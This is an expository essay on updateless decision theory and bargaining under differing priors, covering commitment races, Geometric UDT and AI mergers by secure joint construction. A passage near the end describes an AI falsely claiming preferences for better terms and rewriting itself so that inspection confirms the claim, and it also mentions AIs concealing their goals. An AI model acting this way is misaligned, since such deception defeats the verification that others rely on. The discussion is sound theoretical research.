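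Dai asks how far back such reasoning should go. The paperclip machine might also have made deals before it knew the first digit of pi, or before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. In the discussion, one reader argued that the machine could keep the universe, because a winner who knows it has won has nothing to gain from the loser. Another replied that a machine designing its successor before calculating the digit would want that successor to hand the universe over. The first reader then admitted being confused about the right answer.

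The two machines in Dai's example give the digit the same probabilities, so it is clear what they would have agreed to. If their priors had differed, with the staple machine 90% sure of an even digit and the paperclip machine 90% sure of an odd one, the terms of the hypothetical deal would depend on which earlier state of ignorance they reasoned from, and each could choose one that favored it.

Dai connects the puzzle to two people building an AI together. They could settle the weights on their utilities now, but might find them wrong once they know how capable the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each of them. They could instead let the AI set the weights by a bargaining solution when it knows more. Or they could follow the staple machine's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Dai leaves the choice open. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements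 Under Uncertainty?* considers a similar choice for major powers. Early deals miss later opportunities for reflection, but some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain.

### When both parties refuse to adapt

Now suppose Alice and Bob have no agreement about the cake. Each can demand all of it or offer to share. If both offer to share, they halve it and get 20 each. If only one demands it all, that person gets 30 and the other gets nothing. If both demand it all, they fight, damaging the cake and the kitchen, and each gets −10. This is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to hold firm if the other will back down.

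Alice thinks Bob is either adaptable or stubborn. An adaptable Bob foresees her policy and chooses his best response, while a stubborn Bob demands the whole cake whatever she does. She assigns probability s to the stubborn type.

| Alice's policy | Alice gets from an adaptable Bob | Alice gets from a stubborn Bob | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand the whole cake | 30 | −10 | 30 − 40s |
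| Offer to share, but fight a demand just over a quarter of the time | 20 | about −2.5 | about 20 − 22.5s |
| Offer to share, and give way to a demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy works because it makes a demand worth slightly less than 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 10 = 20 to Bob, so an adaptable Bob prefers to share. Alice's best policy is the first if s is below about 57%, the second if s is between 57% and 89%, and the third if s is higher.

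If Alice and Bob each think there is a 20% chance that the other is stubborn, each expects 22 from always demanding the whole cake, so both demand it and they fight. DiGiovanni makes this point about updateless agents in general. If each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and their priors may not lead them to compatible choices.

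Alice could avoid the fight by waiting to see what Bob demands, but an adaptable Bob would exploit her patience. Even thinking hard about what he is likely to do could weaken her position, because she might convince herself that he is stubborn. She therefore has a reason to commit before she has thought much. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that advanced AI systems might race to commit in this way, and compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. In one example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they cannot avoid a war.

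Any rule for when Alice should let her actions depend on new information must rely on her beliefs. Bob can exploit the result if she applies the rule after learning what he will do. If she applies it beforehand, she has only her prior, and the best policy in the table changes with s.

Defenders of updateless decision theory reply that information cannot harm an agent that applies the theory properly, because the agent can learn a fact and still do what its earlier self would have wanted. That is true when judged by the earlier self's prior. But the earlier self had to decide which facts should affect the agent's actions, and if its prior was poor, it may have decided badly.

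Another proposal is for the parties to rank joint policies, which specify what both of them will do, by a social choice rule they both accept. If Alice and Bob both used the Nash product and valued each person's outcomes by that person's own prior, they would choose their original bet and keep to it. But suppose Bob preferred to merge their priors first, as Dietrich recommends. His rule would choose an equal split, so Alice would claim all of a red cake and Bob would claim half of it. They would first have to agree on the rule, and parties with different ideas of fairness can race to commit to rules just as they can to demands.

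The second policy in the table faces a similar objection. It offers a fair division and resists unfair demands just enough to make them unprofitable. DiGiovanni argues that such a policy solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or adapts to it. Alice has deliberately avoided adapting to Bob's policy, so she has no reason to be confident that he will adapt to hers.

Alice could also be updateless about what she observes but update on the results of her own calculations. She would then have no reason to avoid thinking. However, an opponent who was updateless about calculations too could exploit her by committing first and letting her work out that he had done so. The two kinds of information are also hard to separate sharply.

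Recent work has tried to make failed negotiations less harmful, whatever the parties think is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies. For example, Alice and Bob could agree to leave the kitchen intact if they clash, but to bargain as if a fight would still wreck it. DiGiovanni notes that each party may suspect the other will demand more once a clash would do less harm, and that a promise not to do so is hard to check because it concerns what the other party would have demanded otherwise.

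### Choosing the priors of machines

Two machines could fail to cooperate because they have different priors about each other's private information, even if their owners agreed beforehand on what counts as a good outcome.

Suppose two companies build machines to trade with each other, and both machines follow the Nash bargaining solution. A trade would create a surplus of 30. The seller may have another customer, which would guarantee it 12, but the buyer's machine cannot check. If the customer exists, Nash's solution gives the seller 21 and the buyer 9. Otherwise it gives each of them 15. A seller without another customer will therefore pretend to have one. If the buyer refuses the 21–9 split, that seller will settle for 15, but a seller that does have another customer will walk away.

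If the buyer's machine accepts the demand for 21, it gets 9. If it refuses, it gets 15 when the seller is bluffing and nothing otherwise. It should refuse if it puts the chance that the seller has another customer below 40%. Suppose it puts the chance at 30%, while the seller's machine assumes that the buyer's machine puts it at 70%. A seller that really has another customer then demands 21, the buyer refuses, and they lose a trade that would have left both better off. If both machines had been built around the same figure, whether 30% or 70%, the seller's machine would have chosen correctly between demanding 21 and settling for 15.

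Although a prior is supposed to be what one believes, many priors may be reasonable for a machine with limited computing power, particularly about another machine's private information, which is hard to learn by observation. The owners could therefore agree on priors before they switch the machines on. Choosing these priors is known as the prior selection problem.

One objection is that owners who can coordinate so closely could deploy one machine instead of two. On this view, the underlying problem is that each machine knows too little about its partner, and agreeing on a prior is only one way to deal with that. Owners may still want separate machines so that a single fault cannot stop everything and nobody gains control of a single powerful system. They may also find it much easier to agree on a few priors than on what to do in every possible situation. A single machine would still have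 to combine the owners' conflicting beliefs, and if it followed Critch and Russell's theorem, it would gradually favour the owner who predicted better.

### When a partner may not exist

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies bargains between agents who can never communicate or enforce an agreement. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who reason like us but have different values. If one of them promotes the others' values, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, so all of them may gain.

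Treutlein sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. With a large number n of agents, an agent of type t expects a utility of approximately

(n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′. Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t gives to another agent's being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ creates for type t. The gain from cooperation therefore depends on what agents believe about others after learning their own type.

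In one example, everyone expects three-quarters of agents to value art and one-quarter to value science, and learning one's own type does not change this. Treutlein describes the types as having different prior probabilities but equal posterior beliefs. The prior probabilities are the two types' shares under a single common prior, whereas Alice and Bob have different priors. If all agents serve only their own values, the art type gets 0.75 and the science type 0.25. A version of the Nash solution that weights each type by its prior probability gives them about 0.92 and 0.39. Both types gain from cooperating, the art type by about 23% and the science type by more than half. If the two types were equally common, each would gain 41%.

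The gains shrink much faster if agents think that others are probably like themselves. Suppose the two types are equally common, but each agent gives a probability of p to another agent's sharing its values. If utility is the square root of the resources devoted to a goal, cooperation raises everyone's expected utility by the fraction

√(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / p − 1.

Treutlein also calculates the gains for utility that rises with the logarithm of resources. The last column here applies that formula to a billion units of resources.

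| Probability that another agent shares one's values | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

The square-root column shows what Treutlein, following earlier work by Armstrong, calls a "double decrease". An agent who doubts that the other type exists expects less help from it and also has less reason to help it. The other type reasons the same way, so the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability each assigns to the other's existence. With logarithmic utility, even a small share of the resources achieves a great deal, so the gain falls more slowly.

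Alice and Bob can bet on the colour of a cake if they disagree about it, but doubts about whether the other party exists leave them less to trade. Treutlein derives these results by assuming a common prior and warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains from trade further or "completely break the analysis".

### Revising a prior after noticing something new

An updateless agent may become aware of a possibility that its prior left out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) lets the agent revise its prior when this happens. The agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior, as far as its past actions still allow. It may not revise the prior because of ordinary evidence about possibilities it had already considered.

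In a version of the earlier fight over the cake, Alice chooses only between always demanding the whole cake and giving way if Bob demands it. It has never occurred to her that Bob might be stubborn, so she plans always to demand the cake and expects him to back down. She first thinks of the stubborn type after Bob demands the cake himself.

If she updates normally, she concludes that he must be stubborn, since an adaptable Bob would have backed down, and she gives way. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this new possibility and fights. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have assigned at the start to Bob being stubborn. If her answer is 50%, the policy of always demanding the cake was worth 30 − 40 × 0.5 = 10, so she fights, even though the evidence shows that this Bob will not back down. If her answer is 80%, the policy was worth −2, so she gives way.

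An adaptable Bob can exploit the last of these answers. He foresees that a demand will make Alice think of stubborn people and then give way, so he demands the whole cake and gets it. If Alice had been closed-minded, he would have backed down and she would have got 30. Macé and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would let others exploit the agent in this way. Under that version, however, Alice would follow a policy worth −2 by her revised prior when she could have had 0. They show that an agent cannot always avoid both problems, and they prefer the version that is best by the revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

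In the discussion of the proposal, Kokotajlo objected that commitment races would return in another form, because agents could commit to outlandish strategies so that others would notice the possibility, revise their priors and give in. The reply was that an agent that had known about such strategies from the start would have wanted to give in anyway, so others gain only by pointing out things it would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo asked why this was better than ordinary exploitability, since someone who gives in to threats might also have planned to do so from the start.

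Open-mindedness helps with deals that do not cover every case. If Alice and Bob never thought of a blue cake, they can ask what terms they would have written for one. But it also gives the loser of a bet a new way to back out. Suppose that after seeing the red cake, Bob realises for the first time that bakers can run out of green colouring, and decides that his prior for green should have been 60%. The bet would then have been worth only 18 to him, less than an equal split, so he locks the door. Alice cannot easily tell whether the idea was really new to him.

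### Paying forever on one coin

Open-minded updateless agents who have overlooked nothing keep acting on their priors, however much evidence arrives. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski 2024) gives an example in which Petra learns in the first week that a coin landed tails, and Omega asks her for $100 every week because of that one toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 every week for as long as it predicted that she would have kept paying after tails. By her prior, paying every week is as good a policy as paying once, so she never stops, and after ten years she has paid about $52,000.

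The same thing can happen to Bob. Suppose the colour of the first cake decides who gets a whole cake every week from then on. The first cake is red, so an updateless Bob goes without cake for the rest of his life. If he later learns that the baker owns only red colouring, and that his 90% confidence in green was a bad mistake, he still has to go without, because he ranks policies by the prior that contained the mistake, however strong the evidence against it.

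Demski argues that the problem is general, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior includes strange possibilities. Suppose Petra's prior gave a 50% chance that she would wake up in a world of lizards who generously reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. She would then refuse to pay Omega on Earth because of the lizards' reward, even though she now knows she will never meet them. Updateless decision theory gives the expected answer to counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in the agent's prior interferes.

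One remedy Demski considers is to require agents to "face facts" eventually. At time t, the agent acts updatelessly, using the beliefs it held at some earlier time g(t) instead of its original prior. Since g(t) grows without limit as t increases, every piece of evidence eventually becomes part of the prior. Petra pays for a while and then stops. Unlike open-minded agents, which revise their priors only when they notice a new possibility, these agents also accept ordinary evidence after a delay.

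The longer Alice and Bob take to accept what colour the first cake was, the more of the gain from betting they keep. Suppose each takes k weeks. The loser honours the bet for k weeks and then forces an equal split, so each expects 27 a week during that time and 20 a week afterwards. If δ is the value today of one unit of utility next week, they keep a share of 1 − δᵏ of the gain. With a δ of 0.9 and a delay of ten weeks, they keep 65% of it, and the loser goes without cake for ten weeks instead of forever.

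Demski does not present this as a requirement of rationality. He discusses the objection that an agent who will eventually update is dynamically inconsistent, and so has a reason to turn itself into one who never will. When they sign, Alice and Bob would both prefer to bind themselves permanently and keep the other 35% of the gain. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave its own decision theory unchanged either, and that the objection assumes the agent should trust its prior.

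To show why it might not, Demski imagines programming an updateless AI with humanity's own prior. In this scenario, researchers have narrowed the candidates to two and cannot tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. If the AI gave both equal weight forever, the result could be catastrophic by the standards of the correct prior, so the researchers would want the AI to learn which one to use. Demski argues that people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

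Demski also sketches a way for the hypotheses in an agent's prior to bargain over how much weight each receives, an idea related to what became Geometric UDT in 2025. Petra's tails hypothesis might agree to sacrifice $100 as part of a wider bargain but refuse to do so every week forever.

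## 2025: Bargaining between hypotheses inside one agent

An updateless agent can do badly if its prior favours the wrong hypothesis. Demski argued in a 2024 essay for letting such an agent revise a bad prior, but gave no explicit rule. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) supplies one for updateless decision theory (UDT): the agent chooses its policy by a bargain among the hypotheses in its prior.

The bargaining is a calculation within the agent, not a literal negotiation between hypotheses. The agent calculates how good each policy would be if each hypothesis were true, and treats the results as the utilities of separate parties. These parties disagree as much as possible, because each is certain of its own hypothesis.

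### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's example is a superintelligent machine whose builders have narrowed human values down to two possibilities. Either people value only rainbows, or they value only puppies, and the builders think the two equally likely. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have seen enough of people to know which is true.

The first case is rainbow-world, where filling the world with rainbows is worth 100. The second is puppy-world, where filling the world with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to produce. In the first version of the example, the wrong product is worth nothing, and what the machine would have done in one world doesn't matter in the other. An updateless machine then gives each world what its people value, as an updating machine would.

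In the second version, people place equal value on what happens in their own world and what happens in the world that turns out not to exist. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | First version: expected value | Second version: value if people love rainbows | Second version: value if people love puppies | Second version: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
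| Always make puppies | 45 | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Give each world what its people value | 95 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Give each world the opposite | 0 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

In the second version, a machine using plain updateless reasoning always makes rainbows. If people love puppies, the machine learns this in three seconds but still fills their universe with rainbows.

Valuing events in a world that does not exist is less odd than it may seem, because puppy-world could contain facts about what the machine would have done in rainbow-world. For example, somebody might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics already includes a description of both worlds. The Game of Life is a mathematical system of cells on a grid, and anyone who cares about its patterns even when no computer ever displays them has values of this kind. Beliefs can have the same effect. People who cared only about real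 puppies would also care about a simulation of rainbow-world if they believed that Omega was running it and creating or destroying real puppies according to what the machine did there.

The builders could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may really be nosy.

### How the bargain works

The agent first divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. It then works out the policy π₀ that an agent that updates would follow, which serves as the disagreement point. Finally, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all the hypotheses, of

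E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π₀).

Each term is hypothesis i's gain compared with updating. Demski chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and thinks other bargaining solutions are worth considering.

In the second version of the example, an agent that updates gives each world what its people value, so the disagreement point is (100, 90). Let R be the total amount of rainbows across the two worlds, from 0 for none to 2 for both worlds full. A policy is then worth 100R under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − R) under the puppy hypothesis, so the gains are

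100(R − 1) and 90(1 − R).

If one gain is positive, the other is negative, so no policy improves on the disagreement point for both hypotheses. The product of the gains is −9,000(R − 1)², which is highest when R is 1. The machine therefore makes rainbows in one world and puppies in the other, with an expected value of 95. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, so the guarantee to the puppy hypothesis lowers the expected value by 5 under the builders' own prior.

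Giving each world the opposite of what its people value also sets R to 1. The two worlds have equal weight under both hypotheses, so the formula does not distinguish this policy from the disagreement point. The machine therefore needs another rule to keep its current policy when changing it would gain nothing.

A reader of the proposal noticed that the formula as written is flawed because two losses have a positive product. In the first version of the example, giving each world the opposite leaves the hypotheses with losses of 100 and 90, and their product of 9,000 would be higher than that of any sensible policy. The agent must therefore rule out policies that leave any hypothesis below the disagreement point before it multiplies.

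The guarantee's value depends on how the updating agent chooses. Demski suggests an agent that maximises expected utility by its posterior, or one that uses Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acts on it. The two behave alike when the evidence is conclusive. But if the machine could learn nothing about people, a maximiser would make rainbows in both worlds, and the puppy hypothesis would have a guarantee of zero. Thompson sampling would make puppies half the time, which would raise that guarantee to 90.

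### The honest prior and the fair prior

The hypotheses can gain from trade if each world is better suited to what the other hypothesis values. Suppose puppy-world is so rainy that filling it with rainbows is worth 200 and filling it with puppies is worth only 30, while rainbow-world still offers 100 or 90.

| Policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Expected value |
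|---|---|---|---|
| Give each world what its people value | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Give each world the opposite | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 |

Plain updateless reasoning again chooses rainbows everywhere. Under Demski's rule, the machine gives each world the opposite. The gains over updating are 100 and 60, and no mixture of policies gives a higher product of the two gains.

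This policy still maximises expected utility for some prior. As in Critch and Russell's proof, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum, in this case of the values under the two hypotheses. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights can serve as probabilities. Under Nash's solution the weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so here their ratio is 1/100 to 1/60, which gives 37.5% for rainbows and 62.5% for puppies. By that prior, puppies are the better use of rainbow-world (56.25 against 37.5), and rainbows are the better use of puppy-world (75 against 18.75).

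Demski calls this the fair prior. The honest prior, which is 50:50, describes the builders' actual beliefs and defines the disagreement point. An agent that followed the honest prior could ignore the true hypothesis completely, even with overwhelming evidence for it.

The fair prior alone does not always identify the policy. In the second version of the example, it assigns 47.4% to rainbows and 52.6% to puppies, and under those probabilities every policy in the table is worth 94.7. An agent that had only the fair prior would have no reason to reject making rainbows everywhere. It also needs the terms of the bargain to choose among the tied policies.

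The trade also brings back the problem of the lost bet. Suppose the machine starts up in rainbow-world, learns that people love rainbows, and fills their world with puppies. In return, it would have made rainbows if it had started up in puppy-world, which does not exist. People whose values are as nosy as the hypothesis assumes will think this is a good trade. If they turn out to care mainly about their own world, they will want to switch the machine off, much as Bob wants to lock the kitchen door on a red cake.

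### Objections to the proposal

One reader argued that always making rainbows is the right answer. If people do not mind which world their puppies or rainbows are in, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that the right choice depends on what the 50:50 prior represents. If people's preferences are half for puppies and half for rainbows, the machine should make rainbows. If people have definite values but the builders don't know what they are, the best policy is to serve the true values, and his rule comes close to doing that. He compared this to the frequentist approach in statistics, which seeks guarantees that hold whatever the true quantity is. He saw the disagreement as being about whether one should always maximise one's explicit estimate of expected utility, or sometimes prefer an action known to be better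 by one's true values, whatever they are.

The bargain never leaves a hypothesis worse off than updating would, so it has that advantage over updating, but not over always making rainbows. If people love rainbows in both worlds, always making them is worth 200, while Demski's rule delivers 100. The claim would hold if only the real world counted, since rainbow lovers would get 100 either way and puppy lovers would get 90 instead of nothing. But then the hypotheses would not be nosy, and plain updateless reasoning would already give each world what its people value. Demski came close to conceding this in a draft he posted with his reply, where he wrote that the case for tying the machine's values to ours relies on our values not being nosy.

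Another reader proposed changing the machine's goal instead of its decision theory. The builders could tell it to make its own output match whatever pattern of values it finds in people, without regard to other worlds. That would restore the first version of the example, but it would also discard any concern people have for other worlds. Demski didn't give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero because that would discard the same concern.

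A harder problem arises when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the rainy example also includes one hypothesis on which people want the night sky to be red, and another on which they want just as strongly for it not to be. Trading puppies for rainbows affects neither, so both gain zero and the product is 100 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, no better than at the disagreement point. Any change to the sky would help one of the pair and hurt the other. A reader asked whether a single such pair spoils the whole bargain, and Demski agreed that it does.

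Leaving the pair out of the product would allow this trade. It would not help if every hypothesis had an exact opposite, because then no policy could improve on the disagreement point for some hypotheses without hurting others. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning supplies the hypotheses. He suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition", a subset of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but he does not say how to choose this subset.

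The answer also depends on how the agent divides its prior. Suppose someone splits the rainbow hypothesis in the rainy example into two equally likely halves, according to a fact that doesn't affect anything people value. The gain under the rainbow hypothesis now appears twice in the product, and the best policy turns a ninth of rainbow-world over to rainbows. The rainbow value rises from 200 to about 211 and the puppy value falls from 90 to 80, although the builders' beliefs have not changed.

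Demski therefore offers a second formula that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. Splitting a hypothesis into two identical halves then has no effect, because two halves with exponents of 0.25 count the same as one hypothesis with an exponent of 0.5. Changing the units of utility multiplies every product by the same constant and so doesn't change the choice, which answers a reader's worry that gains smaller than 1 would favour improbable hypotheses. The way the prior is divided into hypotheses still matters when the parts have different gains, because merging them averages those gains before the multiplication. At the extreme, an agent that treats its whole prior as one hypothesis has only one gain to maximise, which is plain updateless reasoning.

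Demski thinks the same method would work for uncertainty about which prior is correct, since one can describe the correct values as facts about the world. When asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, he replied that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities. He added that in updateless decision theory, a probability is more like a measure of how much the agent cares about a possible course of events. If so, a bargain between hypotheses is hard to distinguish from a bargain between parties with different tastes, which was Duffie's point about Alice and Bob.

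### Merging agents that could leave

A hypothesis inside one agent cannot leave the bargain, whereas separate agents can, unless they can merge into one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, used two companies as an analogy for two AIs that want to cooperate. Companies that trade must bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities when one side knows more than the other. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but must keep their managers working in the owners' interest. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities and giving it all their information and assets.

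Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found cases in which AIs would refuse such a merger. In one of them, two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would pay to try its own guess, because the attempt is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to it, more than the dollar. A successor that averaged their priors would give each guess a probability of 45%. An attempt would be worth 1.35 to the successor, less than the dollar, so it would not try to open the safe.

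The problem comes from averaging the priors. A successor that used each AI's own prior to judge that AI's prospects, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, would try both combinations. An outsider might still agree with the cautious successor, because the two attempts together cost 4 and the safe can yield at most 3.

Dai's other case involves a paperclip machine and a staple machine. Each assigns utility 1 to outcomes in which at least 60% of the universe becomes its own product, and 0 to all others. Suppose a successor with control of everything could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 95% and the staple goal with probability 94%. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips, so the staple machine would refuse to merge. The machines could instead toss a coin and build a successor devoted to the winner's goal, which would give the paperclip machine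 a 47.5% chance of success and the staple machine a 47% chance. But once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing to gain from the deal and a strong incentive to renege.

That incentive is one of the main arguments against treating a group of agents as a single maximiser of expected utility. The usual reply is that agents who can merge should reach the Pareto frontier, since any outcome short of it wastes gains that both could have had. If the frontier is curved, the weights on their utilities determine a single outcome, so the agents don't need to toss a coin. If it is straight, they can toss a coin once, at the start, to choose one end of the line, and build a successor that pursues that outcome from then on.

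The reply is right about the waste. If Alice and Bob each keep enough power to secure 10 after losing the bet on the cake, each expects 23.5 from it instead of 27.

Yet someone has to control the robot. Alice could run everything and promise to weigh Bob's interests fairly, which would be efficient if she kept her word, but once in charge she would have little reason to. If Bob thinks she would keep every cake for herself with probability t, he expects 27(1 − t) from handing over control, which is less than 23.5 when t is above about 13%. Married couples and countries likewise accept a lot of inefficiency because each side wants to keep some power over the other.

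### Building a successor together

Alice and Bob would not have to trust each other with the robot if both watched the factory build it. Proponents call this procedure secure joint construction. Two AIs agree on a program, monitor the manufacture of a new machine that runs it, transfer all their resources to the machine, and shut down. The loser of a later bet cannot renege because it has no resources left to withhold. Dai thought it much easier to check a new machine during its construction than to prove what program an existing one is running.

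The AIs can also make the transfer safe for whichever goes first. They can program the successor so that it carries out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone.

Jointly building a successor removes the need for a court, but the parties still have to bargain over the terms. They must also put the right terms into the program. A successor that gave Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights would split a red cake in half on its own, and nobody would be left to press Bob's claim.

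The main objection is that the procedure works only for AIs whose programs state their goals explicitly. If an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching its successor's construction reveals very little about what the successor will do, and the parties have no stated utilities to combine. Even an AI with explicit goals might falsely claim, in the hope of better terms, that it becomes furious when it goes without cake. If the other AI insists on inspecting its program, the first can rewrite itself to make the claim true, so that the inspection confirms it. The benefit of the better terms may outweigh the harm of having changed its goals.

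AIs might learn to open their internal workings to each other on condition that both do so, since each gains from being believed. This is more promising than relying on a very capable AI to work out what the other originally wanted from its history and training record, because the other may be just as capable and put as much effort into concealment. An AI that could reliably detect concealment would also have less need of joint construction.

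Parties who can't verify each other's goals can still use procedures that are in each party's interest to follow. If Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece, neither has to know the other's prior or trust a successor. Each gets half the cake, but they give up the bet on its colour.
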